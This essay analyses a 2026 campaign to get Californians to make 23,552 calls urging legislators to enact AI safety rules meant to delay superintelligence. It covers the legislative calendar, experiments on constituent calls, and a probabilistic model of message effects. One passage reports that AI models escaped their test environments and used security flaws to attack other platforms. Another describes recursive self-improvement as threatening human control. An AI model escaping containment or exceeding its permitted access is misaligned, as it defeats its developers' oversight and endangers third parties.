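# The campaign for 23,552 calls asking California to delay superintelligence

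## The call campaign announced on 23 November 2026

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are headquartered in California, which passed a law on their safety practices in 2025. In November 2026 a state agency recommended much stricter rules. Within a week, an author who writes as "Ben AI Safety" on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed risks from AI, had started a campaign to get those rules enacted. The goal is for Californians to make 23,552 phone calls to their state legislators by 1 May 2027. The organiser hopes that enacting the rules will delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual work.

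*We’re Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026), a short post describing the campaign, asks California residents to find a local "squad" on an online board of AI safety groups and to call their own representatives through the campaign's website, Let's Not All Die. The author thinks many people already have a way of getting others to call, such as hosting potlucks, writing op-eds or giving talks, and should meet others who have had the same idea. The author also writes that there are possible futures in which "23k phone calls in the next 6 months prevent human extinction."

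California's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations, consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. Ben AI Safety says they went to the governor's office, which is true but understates Governor Gavin Newsom's role. He had commissioned them by executive order, and on 18 November he published them as his own next step in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The press also credited him, as in LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). So Newsom needs little persuading, at least in public. The calls go to legislators because only the Legislature can turn the recommendations into statute.

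### What the campaign wants to delay

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, says on its page for contacting representatives, *Take Action on AI*, that if AI keeps improving, people may eventually face systems far smarter than they are, which could transform the world and in the worst case threaten human survival. People who accept this tend to want superintelligence delayed, though they disagree about how long. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, explained why he had signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying, or of humanity losing control over the future, is very low. On that view, a delay would help by leaving time for the risk to fall. The campaign group ControlAI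 wants a global prohibition, arguing that the danger is the same whether an American company, a foreign state or anyone else builds superintelligence.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the route to superintelligence that worries California's officials most. In RSI, AI systems design or build more capable successors, which then do the same. Each generation is better at AI research than the one before, so the next may come sooner, leaving people less time to examine a system before a stronger one replaces it. The governor's office uses the term for the narrower case in which a model designs its successor without human input, and warns of "a loss of human visibility into and control of AI technology development." A broader term, automated AI R&D, covers all research and engineering that AI does to produce new AI, whether or not people direct it. A limit on RSI is thus the recommendation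 most directly aimed at delay. The Governor of California describes a power to cap RSI, but Ben AI Safety shortens this to "cap RSI", which sounds as if a cap is already in place.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the campaign's main reason for calling fails, but some of the state's reasons for acting would still hold. The governor's office also cites dozens of recent cases of models getting out of the environments where companies were testing them and using security flaws to attack other platforms, none of which required superintelligence.

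### The argument for calling

Laid out in order, the argument has three premises:

1. The recommendations are strong enough to meaningfully delay superintelligence.
2. They are likely to become law if Californians make 23,552 calls to their state representatives.
3. Superintelligence is almost certainly not coming before May 2027.

Ben AI Safety links only to the agency's report for the first premise. The report is good evidence of what the agency proposed, but whether the proposals would slow AI development is a separate judgement, and the author doesn't estimate by how many months.

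The second premise comes from a model of messaging campaigns that a user named mdickens posted on Squiggle Hub, a site for probabilistic estimates. Ben AI Safety applied the model to a state of about 40 million people and concluded that 23,552 calls are "most likely enough" to get a law passed.

The third comes from a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes predictions about when AI will reach various milestones. The forecast is for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED AI), which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ben AI Safety takes May 2027 as the earliest reasonable date for TED AI and says it could come up to a year later. The earliest date for TED AI can also serve as an earliest date for superintelligence, because an AI that far exceeds the best humans is also at least as good as them. Superintelligence may well arrive some time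 after TED AI.

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that delaying superintelligence makes human extinction less likely. Most of the campaign's potential recruits probably believe this already. The conclusion about "worlds" in which the calls prevent extinction is much weaker than the premises, because it requires only that such an outcome be possible. Someone deciding whether to spend an evening recruiting callers would want to know how probable it is, which depends heavily on the strength of each premise.

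The third premise is meant to show that the campaign has time, but a law can't delay superintelligence until it takes effect. Ben AI Safety gives a date for the last call but not for when the law would take effect.

### The schedule

The author assumes the calls will follow the first half of an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply, and uses the curve to set a milestone for the start of each month. The last two columns below are calculated from the milestones by subtraction and division.

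| Date | Total calls | Added since previous milestone | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| 1 January 2027 | 203 | 153 | 5 |
| 1 February 2027 | 818 | 615 | 20 |
| 1 March 2027 | 2,788 | 1,970 | 70 |
| 1 April 2027 | 9,618 | 6,830 | 220 |
| 1 May 2027 | 23,552 | 13,934 | 464 |

This treats the milestones as running totals, which Ben AI Safety does not say outright. The numbers themselves pretty much settle it, because they fit a logistic curve (the standard S-curve) almost exactly:

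$$N(t) = \frac{47{,}104}{1 + e^{-0.0453\,t}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of calls and $t$ is the number of days after 1 May 2027 (negative before then). The ceiling of 47,104 is twice the target, so the curve reaches its midpoint on 1 May, when calls come in fastest, at about 530 a day.

On this schedule the total doubles roughly every 15 days through the winter. About 59% of the calls fall in April 2027, and March and April together account for 88%. The early milestones are a poor test of whether the campaign is working. It could hit every target up to 1 February with 818 calls, which a few hundred committed people could make on their own, and still have more than 96% of the calls left to make. The S-curve is an assumption, as the author cites no earlier campaign that grew this way.

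California has 120 state legislators, so 23,552 calls is an average of 196 per office over the whole campaign, and about four a day per office in April. If each caller rang both of their own legislators once, and both calls counted, 11,776 people would be enough, or about three in every 10,000 Californians.

### How a California bill becomes law

Under the state constitution, every Californian is represented by one of the 80 members of the Assembly, who serve two-year terms, and one of the 40 state senators, who serve four-year terms (California State Assembly, *Constitution of the State of California, Article IV*, 2017). A new two-year session opens on 7 December 2026. Newly elected lawmakers take office that day, and members can begin introducing bills (Zavala, *What to expect in next week's new legislative session in Sacramento*, 2026). The campaign therefore started two weeks before anyone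 could introduce a bill for the new session. Its first callers could ask only for support in principle, and some of them may have reached members whose terms were about to end.

Every bill needs a legislator as its author. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts the text and the author introduces it in his or her own house. Neither a committee nor the house may act on the bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the house's members vote to waive the rule. Without a waiver, the earliest date for action on a bill introduced on opening day is 7 January 2027.

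The Rules Committee sends the bill to a policy committee that handles its subject, and a bill that costs the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee. Each committee can pass the bill, amend it, reject it or place it in a "suspense file" for a later hearing. To pass, the bill needs the votes of a majority of the committee's full membership. For months at a time, only one committee's members can vote on a given bill, and most people calling in a phone campaign will live outside those members' districts.

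If the bill advances, the full house votes on it. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. The other house then repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. If it doesn't, three members from each house try to work out a compromise. The final text must be public for at least 72 hours before a vote, except in a declared emergency. The governor then usually has 12 days to sign or veto the bill, and if he does neither, it becomes law. Two thirds of each house can override a veto.

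McCormick (2026), in *The Clock Starts Monday*, argues that the Legislature's calendar determines a bill's fate long before the vote. In 2025, the last odd-numbered year, the California State Senate's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024) gave policy committees until 9 May to report bills without a fiscal effect to the floor of their first house, and fiscal committees until 23 May to report the rest. The final deadline for passing bills in an odd-numbered year typically falls in September, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *State Budget Process and Legislative Process Key Activities and Deadlines*. If 2027 follows the same pattern, April is a good month to call legislators because many bills will still be in committee. In that case, an ordinary bill will probably still be in its first house on 1 May, when all 23,552 calls will have been made.

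Such a bill would take effect later still. An ordinary statute passed in a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January at least 90 days after enactment, and a separate rule applies the same date to bills that reach the governor at the end of the year's sitting. Even a bill signed on 1 May 2027 would not take effect until 1 January 2028, eight months after the earliest date that Ben AI Safety gives for TED AI but within the further year that the author allows.

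One of two faster routes is an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law. It needs two thirds of each house, which the California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California* puts at 27 votes in the Senate; in the Assembly it is 54. The bill must state the facts that make it necessary for the "immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety," and each house votes on that statement separately from the bill. An urgency statute also may not create an office or change the duties of one. If a bill is meant to give state officials new powers over AI companies, its drafters might have to put some of those powers in a separate, slower bill.

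The other route is a special session, which only the governor can call. The Legislature may pass laws in it only on the subjects he names. The 31-day wait applies only to regular sessions. A bill can pass with an ordinary majority, but it then takes effect on the 91st day after the session adjourns, so the session would have to end by 30 January for the law to be in force by 1 May 2027. An urgency statute passed in a special session would still take effect at once. A separate grassroots campaign, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, is asking the governor to call a special session before he leaves office in January.

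Six days before the call campaign began, Moses (2026) warned LessWrong readers in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that anything needed within 6 to 12 months requires an urgency clause or another route, such as the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Moses hoped for a new shutdown law, preferably with immediate effect, once Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom. A bill that moves through the regular session in the spring will go for signature to Becerra, who did not commission the report.

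## Experiments on contacting state legislators, 2009 to 2024

The model behind the figure of 23,552 calls draws on two experiments led by Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University. Bergan randomly chose which legislators would hear from their constituents about a bill, so a large difference between their votes and those of the other legislators would probably be due to the messages. Without random selection, comparing legislators who get many calls with those who get few could be misleading, because people who care about a bill may live mostly in districts whose legislators would have voted for it anyway, and campaigns choose whom to target.

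### Emails in New Hampshire, calls in Michigan

In the first experiment, published in 2009, Bergan worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from an education advocacy group, he randomly divided 120 state legislators into a treatment group and a control group. The coalition used its email software to direct supporters' messages only to the treatment group. New Hampshire has 424 legislators, so the experiment left out most of them.

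Michael Dickens, who built the model, gives the main numbers in *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on whether messaging campaigns are worth the effort. Legislators in the treatment group received about three emails each, which raised support for the coalition's position by 20 percentage points. Dickens was shocked by how few emails that was until he worked out that each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

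The experiment measured two votes that 50CAN describes as pivotal. Email was one of several pressures in the state's fight over smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says the state Senate defeated smoke-free legislation 12 to 11 the year before the state enacted its law. It also says its Action Fund contacted voters about the candidates' positions during the intervening election.

The second experiment used phone calls. In 2011 a nonprofit, the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, was campaigning for a bill that would require every school district in the state to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly assigned all 148 Michigan legislators to a control group or to one of three groups that would get calls. They first sorted the legislators by chamber, party, education committee membership, the partisan lean of the district and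 their record on anti-bullying bills, so that each group would have a similar mix. In a later check, these kinds of traits were not significantly related to the group a legislator was assigned to (p = 0.92).

A political consulting firm then called registered voters in the chosen districts. Its callers read a short script about the bill and about Matt Epling, the student whose death had inspired it, then offered to connect the voter to their local legislator's office for free. If the voter agreed, the caller gave a one-sentence suggestion of what to say and put the call through. The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 completed calls per legislator, depending on the group, and spread them evenly over two weeks.

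Legislators in the three call groups were about 12 percentage points more likely than the control group to vote for the bill on final passage. Bergan and Cole also tested whether the effect varied with ten traits, such as party, gender, seniority and the closeness of the last election. Only party made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for running ten tests.

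Dickens reports that both results are statistically significant, but with samples this small they can still be very imprecise. If the researchers used the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, significance means only that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The interval is roughly symmetric around the estimate, so it could run from just above zero to almost 24 points for Michigan and to almost 40 for New Hampshire.

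Significant results from small experiments also tend to be too large. With a standard error of 6 points, an estimate has to reach about 12 points to count as significant. If the true effect were 5 points, any significant positive estimate would be more than double that. Dickens's model uses smaller effects than the published ones, which seems wise. But one reason to think the published effects are too small is that legislators talk to each other, so some calls may have influenced the control group.

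The finding that 65 calls did no better than 22 is even weaker. Dickens notes that the effect was slightly smaller in the 65-call group, though the difference was not significant. If the four groups were about the same size, each had around 37 legislators, and the standard error on a comparison between two of them would be roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on how lopsided the vote was. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from tripling the calls. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough.

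If he is right, it matters a lot which California offices get the calls. A campaign that recruits through local AI safety groups will probably find many of its callers in the Bay Area and few in the Central Valley. It could reach 23,552 calls with some offices getting a thousand and others none, and the extra calls to the offices that get the most might add very little.

### Why a few messages could change votes

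Politicians are often wrong about what their constituents think. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 politicians about opinion in their districts on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state legislators of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. A legislator who wants to follow local opinion but misjudges it might well change a vote after learning more about what constituents think.

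Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*). Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. In the other half, 50CAN reports, the correlation between local opinion and votes was close to zero. However, the surveys gave legislators a fair sample of opinion, while a phone campaign conveys only one side. A sensible legislator would discount the calls for that reason, but perhaps not by enough.

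Two later, less successful field experiments, described in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021), offered 2,346 sitting legislators information about their constituents' opinions. Most of the legislators showed little interest. A phone call is harder to ignore than an invitation to look at survey results, but the campaign's calls may still have no effect on a legislator who doesn't want to know what constituents think.

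The effects could also be real because a state legislator hears from few people about any one bill. The economist Lucy Page cites a 2018 survey in which 23% of Americans said they had contacted a politician in the past year, but these contacts are spread over every level of government and many subjects. Dickens couldn't find data on how much mail state legislators receive, and infers that they receive little because three emails or 22 calls had such large effects. This inference is a bit circular as an explanation of the effects.

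### Why California may be different

The two experiments covered one bill each, and neither bill had much in common with a law on frontier AI. Bullying was a fairly obscure issue in Michigan politics in 2011, and the alliance told Bergan and Cole that it had done little other campaigning on the bill. At least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights, but the parties had no settled positions. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on more publicised and polarising issues. California's legislators will hear about the AI recommendations from the governor, the press and AI companies even if nobody calls.

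California's districts are also much larger than Michigan's. A member of the Michigan House represents about 90,000 people. A member of the California Assembly represents about 500,000, and a California state senator represents about a million, more than a member of the US House of Representatives represents. Larger districts presumably produce more calls on other subjects, so 22 calls would stand out less.

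Unlike the California callers, the Michigan callers asked for a yes vote on a specific bill, and the researchers looked at the final vote on it. The California calls will probably come well before any final vote. Neither experiment measured whether calls persuade a legislator to write a bill, or whether they help a bill get through the Appropriations Committee.

### Later experiments and voting records

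Most of the later experiments in state legislatures tested lobbyists rather than constituents, but Yan's 2020 experiment tested both. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) briefly describes the results. A call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was "some evidence" that calls from constituents did. This fits Bergan's results but does not strongly confirm them.

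Camp and colleagues ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each, a lobbyist gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers counted how many then publicly supported the lobbyist's position.

| Experiment | Who lobbied, and how | Measure of support | Control group | Lobbied group | Estimated effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
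| 1 | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2 | College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3 | Same lobbyist a year later, by email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 4 | Trade association president, by email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The first experiment is the most relevant to a grassroots campaign. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned for veterans. He met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators in their offices to discuss bills on veterans' affairs. The 95% confidence interval for his effect runs from about −5 to +3 points, well below the 12 points that Bergan and Cole found. The other three experiments provide less evidence about votes because so few legislators tweeted support for anything. In the fourth, no legislator in either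 group did, so the standard error of zero does not mean the estimate is precise.

Camp and colleagues also had a nonpartisan legislative staffer deliver the same information as the veteran, and conclude that the staffer did persuade legislators. The cosponsorship rate was 26.7% with the staffer and 16.3% in the control group, but the staffer had, by chance, a larger share of popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect.

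This may be only limited evidence against calling, because the lobbyists provided technical information about programmes and costs, whereas constituents who call tell a legislator where voters stand. A legislator could reasonably ignore technical information from an interested party and still care what voters think. But Camp and colleagues also make a more general argument that applies to both. Legislators face pressure from party leaders, lobbyists, the press, constituents and others, and these can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes, so most of the time legislators must be ignoring most of them, including phone calls.

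The setting may matter too. In *Social Lobbying*, an experiment published in 2022, Grose and colleagues had a lobbying firm meet randomly chosen targets outside the office. Lobbying over a meal raised public support for the firm's side by 12 points, but lobbying in the capitol did not.

Studies of voting records give mixed answers about whether legislators follow public opinion. Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 votes by state legislators on 32 laws with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their own ideology explained their votes better than constituents' opinion did, and competitive elections made no reliable difference. The published version, Matsusaka (2025), concludes that voters get representation mainly by electing people who already share their views, rather than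 through legislators' fear of losing office. If so, calls may move few members on subjects where they have firm views, though AI safety may still be new enough that many have not formed firm views on it.

Two other studies reach nearly opposite conclusions. Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, in *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, tracked the positions of members of Congress before the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement. They found no sign that members changed their positions as opinion in their districts shifted, and suspect that interest groups mattered more. LSE's *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (2015) argues that constituents may do more than corporate money to decide which bills pass. Dickens examined a 2021 review of this literature by Elkjær and Klitgaard and found that the answers depended heavily on each study's method.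 None of this work isolates the effect of a call, so the experiments should get more weight, even though they are small.

### What happens to a call

Surveys of legislative staff are more encouraging, though staff have good reason to say they listen to constituents. In 2011, the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, asked senior congressional staff how much weight they gave to different kinds of contact. They ranked constituent visits first, then individual messages, then lobbyists, and form messages last. In one survey of staffers, about 70% said that fewer than 50 personal messages would be enough for an undecided member to consider doing what the senders asked. Lobbyists have told Dickens that legislators listen to them more than to constituents, but lobbyists also have an interest in saying so.

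For an older Faunalytics study, *Communicating With U.S. Legislators*, researchers interviewed state legislators or their staff in 77 offices across ten states, including California, in 2004. The interviewees disliked phone calls because they were disruptive, but said that calls and visits influenced them more than letters and emails. The congressional staff had ranked calls slightly below letters and emails. Neither survey observed what anyone did, and I would not choose between a call and a letter on this evidence.

 

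In congressional offices, junior staff or interns typically first check that the person contacting them lives in the district. They then log the message, file it with others on the same subject and find or draft a reply. Most offices also compile a report for senior staff, usually every week. About half of these reports list only the top issues, often the top three or five, and only a quarter include anything constituents wrote. If a call reaches the member at all, it is therefore usually as part of a count.

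State offices have fewer staff and may be less systematic. About half of those in the Faunalytics study kept tallies, mostly on major bills, and many threw away messages from people outside the district. Still, the same habits would favour callers who give their address, name a bill and call in the same week as others. The four calls a day per office planned for April might put AI on an office's list of top issues, but the one or two a month planned for December almost certainly wouldn't.

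Abernathy's 2015 dissertation on communication with Congress tested several factors that might make messages more or less effective, and got mostly null results. These results are only limited evidence against calling, because Abernathy was testing what changes a message's effect, not whether messages have one. They cast some doubt on the confident advice that advocacy groups give about how to write or call.

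The most common advice is to make the message personal. Staff estimate that at least two thirds of what Congress receives is form email, which takes seconds to send. A message in someone's own words takes more effort, so it is better evidence that the sender cares and might remember the issue at the next election. The state offices gave Faunalytics similar advice, though some counted form messages from constituents equally with personal ones. The offices also ranked a form email from a constituent above a personal message from anyone else.

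Neither of Bergan's experiments compared personal messages with scripted ones. The Michigan callers had just heard a script and a suggestion of what to say, and Dickens thinks the New Hampshire emails were probably form letters. So prompted messages can apparently work, at least where legislators receive few of them. A caller on AI probably helps more if they can answer a follow-up question, since the offices in the Faunalytics study considered it a disservice when callers didn't understand their subject.

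Californian officials have a recent reason to be more suspicious of large numbers of messages. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. A public affairs consultant had generated them with CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the district's staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they had not written the comments, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*. The district rejected the limits that June, and the consultant credited the platform with making "the ultimate difference."

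That account comes from a 2026 press release by groups that had supported the limits and wanted a criminal or civil investigation. It doesn't give the number of people the staff contacted, so the share of fake comments could be small or large. The consultant also had an obvious interest in claiming the victory. But if he is right, the volume of comments can still sway officials, even though they can no longer assume it means much. One consultant with the right software produced about as many comments as Ben AI Safety hopes for in calls.

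Phone calls from constituents are harder to fake in bulk than web comments, though AI voices are making it easier. An office that doubts a call can ask for the caller's address or call back. Callers who expect this and can explain in their own words why they called should have little trouble. The campaign's statewide total is unlikely to impress legislators, who can check only the calls to their own office.

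## The 2025 model behind the figure of 23,552 calls

Dickens used the two experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. According to the archive of his newsletter, Philosophical Multicore, he published the estimate on 8 November 2025, about a year before Ben AI Safety based a target on it. He built the model in Squiggle, a programming language in which an input can be a range of plausible values, so its estimates are ranges too.

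### How the model works

The model's first input is how much one message raises the chance that the legislator receiving it will vote the sender's way. The 12-point effect of 22 calls in Michigan is roughly half a point per call, and the 20-point effect of three emails in New Hampshire is nearly seven points per email. These estimates differ by a factor of 12, so they leave the input quite uncertain.

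One legislator is only a small part of a legislature, so the model also needs the number of legislators. And shifting the total matters only if the vote is close. Dickens estimated how often votes are close enough by using congressional records to work out what proportion of outcomes a shift of a given size could have flipped. Together, the inputs give:

$$\text{chance that one message changes the outcome} = \frac{e}{L} \times p$$

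Here $e$ is the effect of one message on its recipient, in percentage points, $L$ is the number of legislators, and $p$ is the chance that a one-point shift in the whole vote changes the result.

For example, one call in Michigan moves one legislator by about 0.55 points, which moves the total for all 148 legislators by about 0.0037 points. The model's median estimate for Michigan is that it takes 17,000 messages to change an outcome. For the published effect to produce that estimate, a one-point shift would have to change the result about 1.6% of the time, which seems reasonable. Dickens assumes each message has a smaller effect, so his value for $p$ is presumably higher.

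The formula in *Writing Your Representatives* multiplies by the number of legislators instead of dividing by it. This is probably a mistake in the summary, not the model, because multiplying would give 17,000 only if a one-point shift changed fewer than one result in a million.

The use of congressional records is a bigger problem, because party margins in Sacramento may be quite different from those in Washington, and recorded votes leave out bills that never reached a vote. Legislative leaders usually avoid holding votes they expect to lose. A campaign could matter a lot by getting a bill to the floor, or fail because the bill died in committee, and the model doesn't account for either.

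Here are the main results. The number of messages for California is a calculation from Dickens's costs, which the next part explains.

| Legislature | Messages per changed outcome: median (90% interval) | Cost of volunteers' time: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 (6,200 to 130,000) | $440,000 ($31,000 to $3.8 million) |
| California | about 120,000 (44,000 to 920,000) | $3.1 million ($220,000 to $27 million) |
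| US Congress | 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million) | $58 million ($4 million to $500 million) |

Dickens also gives means, which are lower, at 15,000 messages for Michigan and $930,000 for California. He calculates them by averaging the number of outcomes changed per message and then inverting the result. For example, if the number of messages needed to change one outcome is equally likely to be 10,000 or 100,000, the ordinary mean is 55,000, but the average chance that a message changes the outcome is about 1 in 18,000. That chance is what matters to someone deciding whether to send a message. Dickens is uneasy about this method because it makes a campaign look better the less anyone knows about it. He leans towards using the median, though he admits that this is probably the wrong fix.

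### From Michigan to California

Ben AI Safety doesn't show how the model and California's population lead to 23,552, and the number is hard to reconcile with Dickens's published results. For California, Dickens estimates only the cost, but the median and both ends of the range are about seven times those for Michigan. If a message takes the same amount of volunteer time in both states, California needs about seven times as many messages, or about 120,000. The 23,552 calls are about a fifth of that, and about half of California's lower bound on the same assumption.

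Population alone can't explain a factor of seven, since California has about four times as many people as Michigan. The federal estimate is also higher than expected. Dickens says he scaled it by population and then doubled it, because Congress is more prominent and probably gets more messages per person. That should make it about 70 times the Michigan figure, but it is about 130 times. Both results would make sense if the model started from a state of five or six million people, roughly halfway between New Hampshire and Michigan, but this is a guess.

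Scaling by population alone is more favorable to the campaign, giving a median of 68,000 messages and a lower bound of about 25,000. That lower bound is close enough to 23,552 that Ben AI Safety may have used the optimistic end of the range. If so, "most likely enough" is nearly the opposite of the model's estimate, which gives odds of about 19 to 1 that the true number is higher.

A more innocent explanation is that Ben AI Safety may have changed the model's inputs, as Dickens invites readers to do. Dickens may also have revised the model since 2025, though no title in Philosophical Multicore between August and 17 November 2026 announces a correction. In any case, 23,552 is far too precise for an estimate whose range spans a factor of 20.

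### 196 calls per legislator

The Michigan experiment provides a better argument for the target. The planned average of 196 calls per legislator is three times the largest number that Bergan and Cole tested, so at first glance most of the calls might add nothing.

But each call would probably stand out less in California's much larger districts. The table below adjusts for this by dividing each state's population by its total number of seats in both chambers.

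| Campaign | Messages per legislator | Residents per seat | Messages per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | 3 | 3,300 | 0.9 |
| Michigan, smallest call group | 22 | 68,000 | 0.3 |
| Michigan, largest call group | 65 | 68,000 | 1.0 |
| California target | 196 | 333,000 | 0.6 |

On this measure, 196 calls to a California legislator equal about 40 in Michigan, well within the tested range. Giving every California legislator the equivalent of 22 Michigan calls would take about 13,000 calls in total. So if the Michigan result carries over, the campaign could fall well short of its target and still have a similar effect.

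Nobody has tested whether the adjustment is right. Dickens points out that Michigan has about seven times New Hampshire's population, and that its legislators received about seven times as many messages. But those are only the numbers people happened to send, and nobody knows whether fewer than three emails would have been enough in New Hampshire, or whether ten calls would have worked as well in Michigan. Michigan also has about 20 times as many residents per seat as New Hampshire, so the ratios don't match at the district level.

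Timing is less favourable to the campaign. The Michigan legislators got all their calls within two weeks, while a bill was pending. On Ben AI Safety's S-curve, legislators would get the most calls in the last two weeks of April, about 7,200 in total or 60 each. That is equivalent to about 12 calls per legislator in Michigan. If offices mainly notice bursts of calls, the organisers should focus less on the monthly milestones and more on having people ready to call in the two weeks before an important vote.

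### From one vote to a law

If changing an outcome in California takes 120,000 messages, then 23,552 calls have about a 20% chance of changing the result of one vote. That is a high chance for a volunteer campaign, but it is far from likely, and the chance of getting a law is probably lower.

Making 23,552 calls would not make success likely, even if that were the right number. A figure such as 17,000 messages per outcome means that, in a campaign of ordinary size, each message has roughly a 1 in 17,000 chance of changing the outcome. Dickens gives the example of 19,000 messages to Congress, which have about a 1% chance of changing a vote, and warns that nobody can "brute-force" an outcome by sending millions.

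Sending 17,000 messages to Michigan's legislators would mean 115 each. If every message added half a percentage point of support, the average for the first 22 calls in Bergan and Cole's study, support would rise by 63 points. No phone campaign will raise it that much. Calls won't change the outcome for a bill that is 30 points short of passing or 30 points ahead.

ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages from constituents to elected officials in the US, about eight times the California target. If all of them had gone to Congress about a single vote, they would have had about a 9% chance of changing it, according to the model. But in 2025, at least, ControlAI's form letter raised general concern about extinction and did not mention a particular bill, and the model doesn't cover messages like that.

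The model's "outcome" is also the result of a single vote, but a California bill has to pass several. Changing the result in the Senate achieves nothing if the bill then fails in an Assembly committee. Calls might help at several stages, so it would be wrong to just multiply the small probabilities for each stage together. Still, calls must be less likely to change whether the bill becomes law than to change the result of some vote along the way.

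In California's last big fight over AI safety, for example, supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI, asked Californians to call their legislators. Those calls may have helped the bill pass the Legislature, but the coalition then had to ask people to call the governor, who vetoed it.

The campaign began before there was a bill, so the claim that the recommendations are "likely to be turned into law" also depends on a legislator introducing them and on the strong parts surviving amendment. A weak law could count as a success in the model even if it did nothing to delay superintelligence.

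The claim that the recommendations are likely to become law if Californians make 23,552 calls could be true because, with Newsom's support, some version of them may well pass anyway. They would then be likely to become law even if nobody called. Anyone deciding whether to join needs to know how much difference the calls make, which is the only thing Dickens tried to estimate.

Two other problems probably reduce that difference. Dickens doubled his federal estimate partly because Congress is more prominent than a state legislature, and frontier AI is unusually prominent for a state issue. Officials also have more reason to distrust mass messages than they did when Bergan ran his experiments. According to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), 22 state and local elected officials asked the attorney general and four district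 attorneys to investigate the large number of allegedly AI-generated comments sent to air quality regulators.

Allowing for all this, the full campaign might raise the chance of a strong law by about two percentage points. The evidence is about as consistent with half a point or five points, but it gives little support to anything above 50%.

Because the model divides by the number of people voting, calls would improve the odds much more if they were aimed at a small group. One member's vote on a committee of 15 carries about ten times the weight it would among Michigan's 148 legislators. When a committee takes up the bill, the few hundred callers who live in its members' districts could matter more than thousands elsewhere, though the statewide total counts all callers equally.

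### Why a call may still be worth making

A two-point improvement is small next to the campaign's promise, but calls take very little time. AI Special Session, a separate campaign, tells supporters that its three calls take about five minutes. At that rate, all 23,552 calls would take about 650 hours, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work.

If the 23,552 calls raise the chance of a law by two percentage points, each call has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of making the difference. Getting one extra law would then take about 33,000 hours of calling on average, or about $1.7 million if volunteers' time is valued at $50 an hour.

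This is less than the $3.1 million in Dickens's own estimate for California, even though it assumes that each message is only a tenth as effective. His estimate is higher because it assumes people write each message themselves and value their time highly, at about $26 per message, or half an hour at $50 an hour. He estimates that form letters take about a tenth as long, but they also have less influence. Short calls may have less influence too. Neither total includes the time organisers spend finding callers.

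Dickens thinks $3.1 million for a California AI law "sounds like a great deal". He says California's rules matter less than federal ones, but more than a tenth as much, and his estimate for changing a vote in Congress is 19 times higher. Five minutes is easy to justify for someone who agrees with him about the value of such a law and already knows whom to call, even if the two-point guess is several times too high.

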